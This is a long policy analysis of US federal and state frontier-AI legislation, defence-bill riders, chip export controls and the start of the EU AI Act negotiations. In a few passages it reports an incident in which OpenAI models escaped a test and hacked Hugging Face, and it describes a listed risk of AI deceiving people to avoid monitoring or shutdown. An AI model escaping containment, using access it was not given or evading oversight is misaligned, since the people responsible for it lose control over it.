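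The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. One of its Democratic sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had asked for a committee vote that month and for new rules on containing models during tests, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). The request followed an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The bill already counts "loss of control" of a model as a reportable incident but doesn't define the phrase.

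### A strict state and a state with no rules

Suppose two states have equal populations. One has a strict law on frontier developers that prevents 10 units of harm to its residents each year, and the other has no law. Congress is considering a federal rule that would prevent 6 units a year in each state. Where both a state and a federal rule apply, residents get the stronger protection.

Over three years, the period of preemption in the June draft, the strict state's law alone prevents 30 units of harm. A federal ceiling prevents 6 units a year in each state, or 36 in total, which is 12 fewer in the strict state and 18 more in the other. With a federal floor, the strict state still prevents 10 units a year and the other prevents 6, for a total of 48. The table changes one assumption at a time.

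| Assumption | State law only | Federal ceiling | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 30 | 36 | 48 |
| Negotiators weaken the federal rule from 6 to 4 | 30 | 24 | 42 |
| The federal rule starts a year late | 30 | 24 | 42 |
| The strict state's law protects both states | 60 | 36 | 60 |
| The strict state would have raised its protection from 10 to 14, then 18 | 42 | 36 | 60 |
| The strict state can't enforce its law well, and prevents only 5 | 15 | 36 | 36 |
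| Meeting two sets of rules costs 5 units a year | 30 | 36 | 33 |

A ceiling beats a floor only in the last row, and only because meeting both sets of rules costs more than 4 units a year. The case for a single national standard, which the sponsors made again in July, therefore depends on how much duplication costs. It may not cost the largest developers much, because the California, New York and Illinois laws have nearly identical transparency rules and a company can publish the same safety plan everywhere.

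The fourth row is awkward for supporters of preemption, who complain that California's rules change the model sold in Ohio. If that is true, the rules also protect people in Ohio, and a weaker federal ceiling would make both states less safe.

But the assumption that a strict state law prevents 10 units may be too generous. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law. Suppose instead that the state law prevents only 4 units a year in each of the two states. It then prevents 24 over three years, and the ceiling is better because it prevents 36. But if the state would have raised the yearly figure from 4 to 8 in the second year and 12 in the third, its law would have prevented 48, and the ceiling is worse.

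This is roughly how Bullock could think the June framework is better than any existing state law and still oppose it. His conclusion depends on a forecast that states will pass much stronger laws by 2029. The states' record so far is some evidence against that forecast, as is the White House pressure that stalled several frontier bills in 2026. But Mythos changed the views of officials who had dismissed these risks for months, and another such shock could change the views of state officials too.

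The sponsors' best defence is that Congress may never pass a floor, because a floor would give no relief to the companies and Republicans who want relief from state laws. In the first row, a floor adds 18 units to what the state law achieves and a ceiling adds 6, so holding out for a floor is worthwhile if it has more than a third of the ceiling's chance of passing. That chance has changed a good deal since June.

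### What each side gets without a deal

Before Mythos, companies could expect to face a few state laws and a friendly White House if Congress passed no federal law. Mythos and the order against Fable made that position much less comfortable. Shortly before the June draft appeared, the president signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new models. A week after the draft, the Commerce Department showed that it could take a model off the market with almost no procedure. Bullock argued that without legislation, officials would keep handling dangerous models case by case, under powers Congress had written for other purposes. That gave developers a new reason to want a law and supporters of safeguards a reason to worry about holding out too long.

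The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Reuters reported that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The companies promised these audits without getting any relief from state laws in return, which makes it harder to ask supporters of state laws to accept preemption in exchange for audits.

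But the accord could reduce the pressure for a law, since lawmakers can now tell constituents that auditors are already at work. The government can't fine a company for abandoning a voluntary promise. Bullock's warning about the Illinois audits applies here too, because a company that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act would have added licences, penalties and public reports.

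The Democrats' midterm victory then strengthened their position, because they will control both chambers and state laws will remain in force if talks fail. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Her revisions make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. They also provide for corrective orders, which would address the bill's weakest point, and for independent evaluators. The summer's critics had asked for much of this, so the election may not fully explain the changes, but she no longer needed to offer as much preemption to get a hearing in the House.

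Her House colleagues Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, have outlined a separate proposal, the SAFE AI Act. That outline and Trahan's summary will need full legislative text in the new Congress, since the July bill will lapse when the current Congress ends.

By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, so a federal floor would still need four Republican votes to end debate, as well as Trump's signature. Companies have less reason to support a floor than the July bill, because a floor would leave them facing state laws as well as federal ones. Trahan might still offer them the rule that Washington can restrict a dangerous model only through a set procedure, with a hearing and a judge. After what happened to Fable, some developers might value that more than relief from California's reporting rules. If it isn't enough, Republicans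 would most likely ask for the ceiling on state laws in three subjects that Trahan accepted in July, and Democrats could reasonably insist that it begin only when the federal audits do.

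## AI provisions in the annual US defence bill

Like most AI bills, the recently introduced FRONTIER Act has not made it out of committee in the House. Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets policy and spending limits for the armed forces, every year for more than half a century, so sponsors of stalled bills try to attach them to it. In September 2024 senators released a package of 93 amendments to that year's NDAA, which Axios' *The tech provisions in the Senate NDAA amendment package* (2024) called one of the only vehicles left for new policy before that Congress ended.

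Congress finished the defence bill for fiscal 2026 in December 2025. In the last weeks of negotiations, lawmakers were also bargaining over housing policy and the repeal of sanctions on Syria, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*.

### Who can keep a provision out

The Armed Services Committee of each chamber writes its own version of the bill. Negotiators then merge the two into one text, and each chamber votes on it as a whole. At that point, senators who oppose a rider can remove it only by voting down the entire defence bill. By contrast, senators could remove the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill without rejecting the rest of it.

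A rider is therefore safer in the final defence bill than in most others, but it is harder to get it there. Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said in November 2025 that negotiators add outside measures "when the four corners of the committees of jurisdiction agree to it". The four corners are the chair and the senior minority member of the committee that handles the subject in each chamber. For limits on state AI laws, those committees are Energy and Commerce in the House and Commerce in the Senate, and one of the four members was Maria Cantwell, who had just led the fight against the moratorium on such laws. For chip exports, the committees are Foreign Affairs in the House and Banking in the Senate.

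Party leaders can also keep a measure out, since they decide what comes to a vote, and the president can threaten a veto. Suppose a rider needs the consent of nine people: the four corners, the two party leaders in each chamber and the president. If each is 90 per cent likely to agree and they decide independently, all nine will agree less than 40 per cent of the time. In practice, gatekeepers influence one another and can trade consent for changes elsewhere in the bill. The 2025 bill ran to more than 3,000 pages, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Still, removing a provision is clearly much easier than adding one.

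### State laws and chips in the fiscal 2026 bill

In November 2025 Trump publicly asked Congress to put a ban on state AI laws in the defence bill. *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025) reported that House Republican leaders pressed for the ban and that the argument ran through the Thanksgiving recess. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, led the final push. Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state rules, according to a Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal (2025).

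Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the ban a giveaway to big technology companies. Rogers opposed the ban because the four corners had not agreed. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, said the White House was looking for wording that preserved states' rights but that both sides were "kind of dug in". On 2 December Steve Scalise, the second-ranking House Republican, conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The final text appeared on 7 December without it, and Trump signed his executive order on state AI laws four days later.

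The ban's supporters had very little to show doubtful lawmakers. Two days before the text was due, Adams (2025) noted in *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* that nobody outside the talks knew the precise wording, so it was unclear whether state laws protecting children would survive. In public, supporters argued for the ban by citing investment and competition with China. As with the broadband deal, they were not advertising any federal safeguard in return, and several lawmakers wanted a national framework first.

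The same negotiators also removed the GAIN AI Act. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote it to make chipmakers offer their advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China or other adversaries. After the Senate passed it, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lobbied against it with White House backing, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Banks later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill.

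In negotiations over the same bill, Trump kept one rider out but could not add another, the ban on state laws. This is what one would expect if every gatekeeper can veto a provision, although the ban also had many more opponents in Congress than the other rider did.

Banks's office says that a January 2026 Commerce Department rule on exports of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind its Blackwell line, adopted the core principles of GAIN AI. But an administration can change its own rule far more easily than Congress can change a statute.

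Limits on American investment in Chinese technology survived in John Cornyn's FIGHT China Act. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, counted the act among his committee's wins (Senate Banking Committee, *Chairman Scott Celebrates Key Banking Committee National Security Wins*, 2025). His position as one of the four corners helped the act survive. The Senate passed the defence bill 77 to 20 on 17 December, and Trump signed it the next day.

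Support from the administration did not guarantee that a provision would survive either. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, wrote a provision protecting the military's right to repair its own equipment, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth originally backed it. Negotiators dropped it in the closed talks. Warren blamed defence industry lobbyists, according to The Washington Times (2025).

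Section 1535, the provision in the finished law closest to AI safety, set up a committee of senior defence officials to forecast AI development, study the threats, draw up policies to reduce the risks and plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI). An earlier draft defined AGI by its potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, but the final text leaves the term undefined, as Lawfare pointed out. The committee puts no duties on AI companies, which probably helped the provision pass.

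### Three chip bills in the fiscal 2027 bill

The House Armed Services Committee approved the fiscal 2027 bill on 4 June 2026 after heated debates about the Iran war, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). In mid-July the senators managing the Senate version added three chip bills to the manager's amendment, a package of changes that senior senators have already accepted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of all three with bipartisan support, and Senators Banks and Warren had pushed for them.

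The same week, Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on the defence bill because of the war and the bill's cost, according to a news item that Senator Jim Banks' office reposted as *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared a bill passed by the full House with one approved only by a Senate committee. The chip bills therefore depended much more on the final negotiators than on any Senate vote.

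The AI OVERWATCH Act, written by Banks, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for 18 months. The Commerce Department would have to license exports of less advanced chips individually rather than give blanket approvals. Before licensing an export, it would have to certify to Congress that the sale would not reduce American supply, break existing controls on who may use the chips or let unauthorised people use them remotely. Faisal adds that Congress would have 30 days to block a licence, and that the bill also targets Chinese companies that use advanced chips in overseas data centres. The supply certification looks like a remnant of GAIN AI, but it is weaker because Commerce officials would judge whether supply was adequate, whereas GAIN AI would have put a duty directly on chipmakers.

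The ban would last 18 months, down from two years in an earlier version. If it starts when the president signs the bill this December, it would end in June 2028, leaving Trump about seven months in office in which he could approve sales or offer them to Beijing. A two-year ban would have left him only a few weeks.

The Chip Security Act would require companies to track the advanced chips they ship abroad, to catch smuggling. In July, Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, described a requirement that exported chips carry a mechanism for verifying their location. By December, Faisal described a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring. If that reflects a change in the text, it is another concession, because an inventory check depends on the honesty of whoever counts the chips.

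The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, which would particularly affect the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their controls into line. An earlier version would have banned companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, but after negotiations the bill would instead require them to get American permission. Replacing a fixed rule with an official's decision is a common way to dilute a bill. The new version could be as strict as a ban or have no effect, depending on how many permits the Commerce Department grants. ASML expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China, so it has good reason to apply for permits.

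By early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the three bills, and only Scott had not. On 3 December he signalled his support for the first time, according to Politico's report in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December, so any of these details could still change.

Trump's position is less clear. As of July, the administration had not said publicly what it thought of the bills, and the reports of Scott's decision mention no objection from the White House. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill as writing Trump's own export policy into law, which is clever politics because a president can't easily complain about a law that affirms his policy. But the bill would take away his freedom to change that policy in talks with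 Beijing, which denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

### Nvidia at the Senate hearing

At a televised hearing on 3 December, senators questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about the company's compliance with export controls. According to Faisal, Huang acknowledged that people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China.

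Scott endorsed the chip bills shortly before opening that hearing, which may have influenced his timing. The hearing can't explain how the bills got that far, because they had been in the Senate manager's amendment since mid-July, and the House committee had already advanced versions of them by then. Only Scott's consent was still missing, and it would have been awkward to withhold on the day of a hearing about smuggled chips.

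Nvidia also changed its behaviour. On 30 November it announced that neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install software that can track its processors for American auditors. The Chip Security Act would require this, among other things. At the hearing Banks asked Huang, "now you're saying you're for it?", referring to a bill Nvidia had once fought.

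The smuggling probably made it harder for Nvidia to lobby openly against the bills, but the company also had less to protect than in 2025. It had told investors to expect no revenue from China and had stopped selling H200 chips there under licence, though it still took in $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the latest quarter. The White House had also supported Nvidia in 2025, so comparing the two years can't show how much the smuggling mattered.

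### Permission to slow down together

Senators also tried to use the defence bill for a measure aimed directly at dangerous AI. A developer that delays a model on its own because it could help someone build a weapon risks losing customers to one that doesn't. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back what they sell, so if two developers agreed to delay such a model, a rival or customer might sue them, and a court might not accept safety as a justification.

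On 13 July Banks and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, filed an amendment to remove that legal risk (Congressional Record, 2026). It would let companies share information and help each other with certain AI risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI, provided they first notified the attorney general in writing of the risk and the planned restrictions.

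The risks on the list include help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons and damage to critical infrastructure. They also include AI that makes itself much harder to monitor or switch off, for example by deceiving people, and AI that improves itself in ways that could lead to any of these harms. The list also includes theft or misuse of AI by countries such as China. It covers both the fear of losing control of AI and the fear of Beijing, which may be why a Democrat from California and one of the Senate's leading China hawks sponsored the same text.

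A company sued under antitrust law would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for safety. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement but would not have to approve it beforehand. One weakness is that the text's explicit rule against price-fixing, market-sharing and boycotts covers the exchange of information but not joint delays, so a court would have to work out the companies' motives to identify a sham delay. Another is that the notices to the attorney general would be secret, so the public might never learn that several companies had judged a model too dangerous to release, which is the kind of fact incident-reporting laws are meant to reveal.

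A House amendment, Latta's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, was nearly identical to the Senate version but would have sent the notices to the Federal Trade Commission as well and let it go to court too.

In September the chief executive of Anthropic publicly called for antitrust permission so that rivals could coordinate a slower pace of development. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, responded that in his personal view "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later dismissed the companies' request as an attempt to protect themselves from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Critics of corporate power, who rarely side with the administration, agreed. *How to Govern the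 Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) called the request a ruse.

The critics have a point, because companies that are ahead gain if everyone agrees to slow down. But the Schiff–Banks text does not give companies a general licence to set the industry's pace, since it ties each delay to a listed risk. Companies may not need the exemption if existing law can already tell genuine safety cooperation from collusion, a question that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put to its contributors. In that case, the exemption would mainly give companies certainty. Ferguson's remarks probably made that certainty more valuable, since no company would now want to rely on the FTC's goodwill.

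Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow AI antitrust exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. Early December reports describing the chip bills as agreed do not mention the exemption. With the administration hostile and the final text unpublished, its chances look poor.

### Whether chip controls are safety rules

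The five efforts had very different outcomes, but none would require a frontier developer to test a model, hire an auditor or report an incident.

| Measure | Who would gain | Who would pay | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on state AI laws (fiscal 2026) | AI companies | States, and people their laws protect | Dropped |
| GAIN AI Act (fiscal 2026) | American buyers of chips | Nvidia and other chipmakers | Removed, then partly revived in a Commerce Department rule |
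| FIGHT China Act (fiscal 2026) | Supporters of limits on China's military technology | American investors in Chinese technology | Law |
| Three chip bills (fiscal 2027) | American AI companies and the US military | Chipmakers, equipment makers and Chinese AI companies | Agreed by leaders, text not yet released |
| Antitrust exemption (fiscal 2027) | AI companies that want to slow down together | Perhaps their rivals and customers | Unsettled |

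The sponsors of the chip bills mostly don't describe them as AI safety rules. Banks said that the United States is in an AI race with the Chinese Communist Party and that "the winner will determine the future of global military superiority". His bill would also order the Commerce Department to write an American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had criticised the FRONTIER Act for giving whistleblowers too little protection, endorsed all three chip bills. It cited America's lead and China's military, and did not mention accidents or loss of control.

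Chip controls could still make AI safer in two ways. If Chinese companies can train fewer powerful models, fewer developers can cause a catastrophe, and American companies with a longer lead can spend more time on testing. The first argument is reasonable, at least until China makes enough good chips of its own. The second depends on what companies do with the time. Nothing in the three bills requires them to spend it on testing, and a government strategy for winning a race discourages this.

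The Chip Security Act has the best claim to be a safety measure. A government that knows where advanced chips are can look for large undeclared training runs, much as nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras to track uranium. Location data would show that ten thousand chips were in one building, but not whether the company using them had tested its model before release.

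## Frontier safety laws in California and New York

California and New York have both passed safety laws for frontier developers as standalone bills, without attaching them to a budget or defence bill or combining them with broadband money or a children's bill. The safeguards were still weakened considerably, because both governors could veto the bills and wanted weaker ones.

### California's two bills

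Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both of California's bills. The California Legislature passed the first, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He signed the second, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for companies whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
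| Testing | Test each model for critical harm before release, and keep records that let others repeat the tests | Publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risk, and summarise the results when releasing a model |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No limit |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down promptly | No duty |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | No duty, though companies must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
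| Liability | Attorney general could seek damages, including punitive damages | No damages |
| Transparency | Publish the safety plan and audit reports, with redactions | Publish the safety plan and a report on each new model, with redactions |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents |
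| Largest penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training computation, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have made it illegal to release a model with an unreasonable risk of helping someone cause mass casualties, even if the developer had followed its own safety plan. SB 53 lets each company set its own safety standard in its plan. The plan must cover ten subjects, including how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and responds to incidents, but a weak plan that covers all ten is lawful. The attorney general can sue a company that doesn't follow its plan.

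For a model that cost $1 billion in computation, SB 1047's largest penalties would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. SB 53's limit is $1 million whatever the model cost. This comparison slightly overstates how much stricter SB 1047 was, because its large penalties would have applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, while SB 53's also cover a missed report. Frontier developers with revenue below $500 million must also report incidents under SB 53, but its penalty section names only the larger companies.

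Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group of employees SB 53 protects. California's general whistleblower law still protects an engineer outside the safety team who reports that a company has broken SB 53, but not one who reports a danger that breaks no law. The second case is more likely because SB 53 lets companies set their own standards.

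Newsom had objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of their use, and could give the public a false sense of security. He convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025, and Wiener then used its recommendations to expand SB 53. A California Legislature analysis called the expanded bill "much narrower than its predecessor", SB 1047.

A respectable argument for the narrower law is that in 2024 there was no agreed test for an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, so a developer could not have known beforehand what a court would accept. Published plans and incident reports give legislators evidence for writing a better standard later. Lobbying also played a part, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). The need to gather evidence first doesn't explain the whistleblower amendments, since employees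 are one of the best sources of evidence.

### A public computing cluster

Both bills also proposed CalCompute, a publicly owned cloud computing cluster that would give more people access to computing power for AI research. SB 53 creates a 14-member consortium, with seats for universities, unions and public interest groups, to design the cluster and, if possible, place it within the University of California. Wiener's original SB 53, in early 2025, contained only CalCompute and whistleblower protections. He added the safety plans and incident reports in July.

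CalCompute, a public computing cluster, gave people with little interest in catastrophic risk a reason to support SB 53. A California Legislature analysis lists three sponsors, the state's term for outside organisations that propose and promote a bill. Encode and the Secure AI Project work on AI safety, while Economic Security California Action campaigns on economic inequality. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), the announcement from Newsom's office, presented the law as good for innovation as well as public safety, and CalCompute makes that easier to argue.

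But CalCompute can't explain why Newsom signed one bill and vetoed the other, because it was in both. It probably helped more in the legislature, where the Senate's final vote on SB 53 was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). SB 53 also didn't fund the cluster. The CalCompute section takes effect only if legislators appropriate money for it, while the safety duties began on 1 January 2026. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, companies would have received relief from state laws well before the audits began.

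### New York's rewritten law

New York's sponsors, state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, started with a bill close to SB 1047. An early New York State Senate draft required yearly independent audits and protected whistleblowers, including contractors and unpaid advisers. The sponsors had dropped both provisions by June 2025, when legislators passed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act. The act still banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

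Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal that copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). After a stalemate, the two sides agreed on a version based on California's law with some stronger provisions. Hochul signed the original act in December "on the basis of this agreement", according to her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

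New York governors often sign a bill in return for a promise that legislators will change it in the next session, through bills known as chapter amendments. Here the governor took the risk, because the June version would have remained law if legislators had broken their promise. Legislators introduced the amendments on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed them on 27 March.

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Agreed in December and enacted in March 2026 |
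|---|---|---|
| Companies with the full duties | Those that had spent more than $100 million on computation to train frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Release | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders to stop violations | Attorney general could seek them | Not mentioned |
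| Oversight | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The sponsors regained the 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, which starts once a company has good reason to believe one has occurred. California allows 15 days from discovery. The sponsors also made companies describe "in detail" how they "handle" each risk, while California requires them to describe only how they "approach" it. Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country. That was a fair claim when the only other such law was SB 53, but the result was much weaker than the bill he had passed six months earlier.

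Like the FRONTIER Act's money tests, the revenue test misses developers that spend heavily but sell little. It may also miss Chinese AI companies, which tend to have lower revenue, according to Route Fifty. The June version would have covered such companies based on their spending on computation.

The new office may prove to be the sponsors' best gain. Under the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, it can write rules and add reporting requirements, and large developers must pay its operating costs. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, has no comparable power to add requirements.

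The sponsors gave up more on the definition of an incident than they won back on the reporting deadline. The June version counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as an incident if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It also counted the critical failure of technical controls. The amended act uses California's definition, under which a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. New York therefore requires companies to report faster than California does, but not to report more kinds of event.

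### Bargaining with a governor who can veto

Wiener and the New York sponsors gave up parts of the safeguards in their bills to get their governors to sign what remained. As far as the public record shows, this was not logrolling. Legislators in either state can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in both houses, but California's have not done so for more than 40 years.

Suppose a strong safety bill is worth +10 to its sponsor and −3 to the governor, who would veto it on its own. A weak version is worth +4 to the sponsor and +1 to the governor. If they negotiate over only this bill, the sponsor accepts the weak version, because a veto would leave her with nothing. Now suppose the governor also wants a housing bill, worth +5 to him and −2 to her, and needs her help to pass it. If they enact both the housing bill and the strong safety bill, she gets +8 and he gets +2, so both do better than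 with the weak version.

In this example, linkage preserves the safeguard because the sponsor can offer the governor something else instead. This only works if the governor needs the sponsor's help, and a single legislator seldom has that much to offer. The trade also leaves people who dislike the housing bill worse off.

A governor's power in these talks is limited too. Hochul wanted credit for regulating AI and wrote after the deal that New York was setting the national standard. A veto would have denied her that credit, which probably explains why she gave way on the deadline after treating her first proposal as final. Newsom had shown in 2024 that he was willing to veto, so Wiener had more reason to write a bill that the governor's own experts had effectively endorsed.

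### Bills with one subject

California's constitution requires a statute to cover only one subject, which its title must express. The courts interpret this rule generously and ask whether a bill's parts are reasonably related to one another or to a common purpose. But in *Harbor v. Deukmejian* (1987), the state's Supreme Court rejected "fiscal affairs" as the single subject of a long bill that changed many unrelated laws.

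SB 53 is formally titled an act "relating to artificial intelligence". That subject is broad enough to cover safety plans, whistleblowers and a computing cluster, although the cluster does not help detect dangerous models. Wiener could not safely have added a highway project in an undecided senator's district to win that senator's vote.

New York's constitution applies its single-subject rule only to private and local bills, so a general law can combine almost any subjects. One 2026 New York State Senate budget bill covers environmental reviews for the Second Avenue Subway, tax financing for transit and the marketing of dairy products. The RAISE Act's sponsors could have tried to include it in a package like that, but it passed as a separate bill. A safeguard can therefore pass by itself without a single-subject rule, though California's rule limited what Wiener could have tried.

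These rules restrict only packages. Legislators can still trade votes on separate bills, though those promises are easier to break.

Congress has no general single-subject rule because the US Constitution doesn't contain one and lets each chamber set its own procedures. Most states adopted theirs in the nineteenth century, largely in reaction to logrolling and hidden provisions. The House requires amendments to be relevant to the bill but can waive the requirement. The Senate requires relevance only in certain circumstances, and the Byrd rule covers only budget reconciliation bills, like the one used in 2025. Adding a single-subject rule to the Constitution would need two-thirds of both chambers and the approval of 38 states, and it would stop congressional leaders from combining unrelated subjects in one bill, as they do every year.

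A rule like California's would have made it hard to put AI laws in a tax bill or chip controls in a defence bill. It would not necessarily have stopped the FRONTIER Act, since the Act's audits and its limits on state laws both concern AI. The rule would have blocked trades between AI and other subjects more reliably than trades within AI policy that weaken a safeguard.

### The laws in practice

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish their safety plans and a report with each new model. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house. These summaries and reports of safety incidents are confidential, but the state must publish anonymised accounts of incidents from January 2027. By then, the Department of Technology must also recommend whether to change the law's thresholds. Under SB 1047, a state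 agency would have updated the computation thresholds itself. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in applying SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

Illinois followed in 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Legislators passed it almost unanimously in May, despite Trump's order against state AI laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The act builds on the California and New York laws and adds a yearly independent audit, which neither state had managed to keep in its law. But Illinois auditors check whether a company follows its own policies, whereas SB 1047's would have checked whether it met the bill's duty of reasonable care.

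In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), and Wiener called this a mistake. SB 1047 would probably have covered it because its broader definition of an incident, like that in the original RAISE Act, included a model acting on its own and a failure of technical controls.

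OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). New York's act will take effect on 1 January 2027 with the same narrow definition. Its new office could require more reports by regulation, without the governor signing another bill.

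## The final negotiations on the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act both regulates powerful AI models and limits how police may use AI, so negotiators had to settle the two subjects in one deal, whereas California and New York passed their frontier safety laws as stand-alone bills. The EU negotiators reached their deal in December 2023 after about 37 hours of talks. The rules for models were stronger than France, Germany and Italy had wanted, and the limits on police were weaker than the European Parliament had wanted. The usual account is that Parliament accepted weaker limits on police to keep the rules for models, which is plausible but goes further than the evidence.

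### How a trilogue works

The European Commission proposes EU laws, and Parliament and the Council of national governments must both approve the same text. Negotiators for all three work out that text in closed meetings called trilogues. Spain held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023, so Spanish officials negotiated for the governments. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, were Parliament's lead negotiators.

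The negotiators use a table that sets each institution's version of a clause beside the others, with a column for agreed wording. They mark settled clauses green and disputed ones red. Before each round, the presidency asks the governments' ambassadors how far it may move. By convention nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, so either side can reopen a settled clause if it dislikes the outcome on a disputed one. The whole law is therefore a package deal, like those Kardasheva studied. The convention also makes any particular trade hard to prove, because every clause formally depends on every other.

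In the Council, the Act needed the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Any four governments representing more than 35 per cent could block it. France, Germany and Italy represented about 47 per cent, so they needed only one more government to stop the Act.

### Two disputes before the last round

The Commission's first draft in April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models, which companies can adapt to many tasks. ChatGPT made these models famous in November 2022, while the law was still under negotiation. Most negotiators at first called them foundation models.

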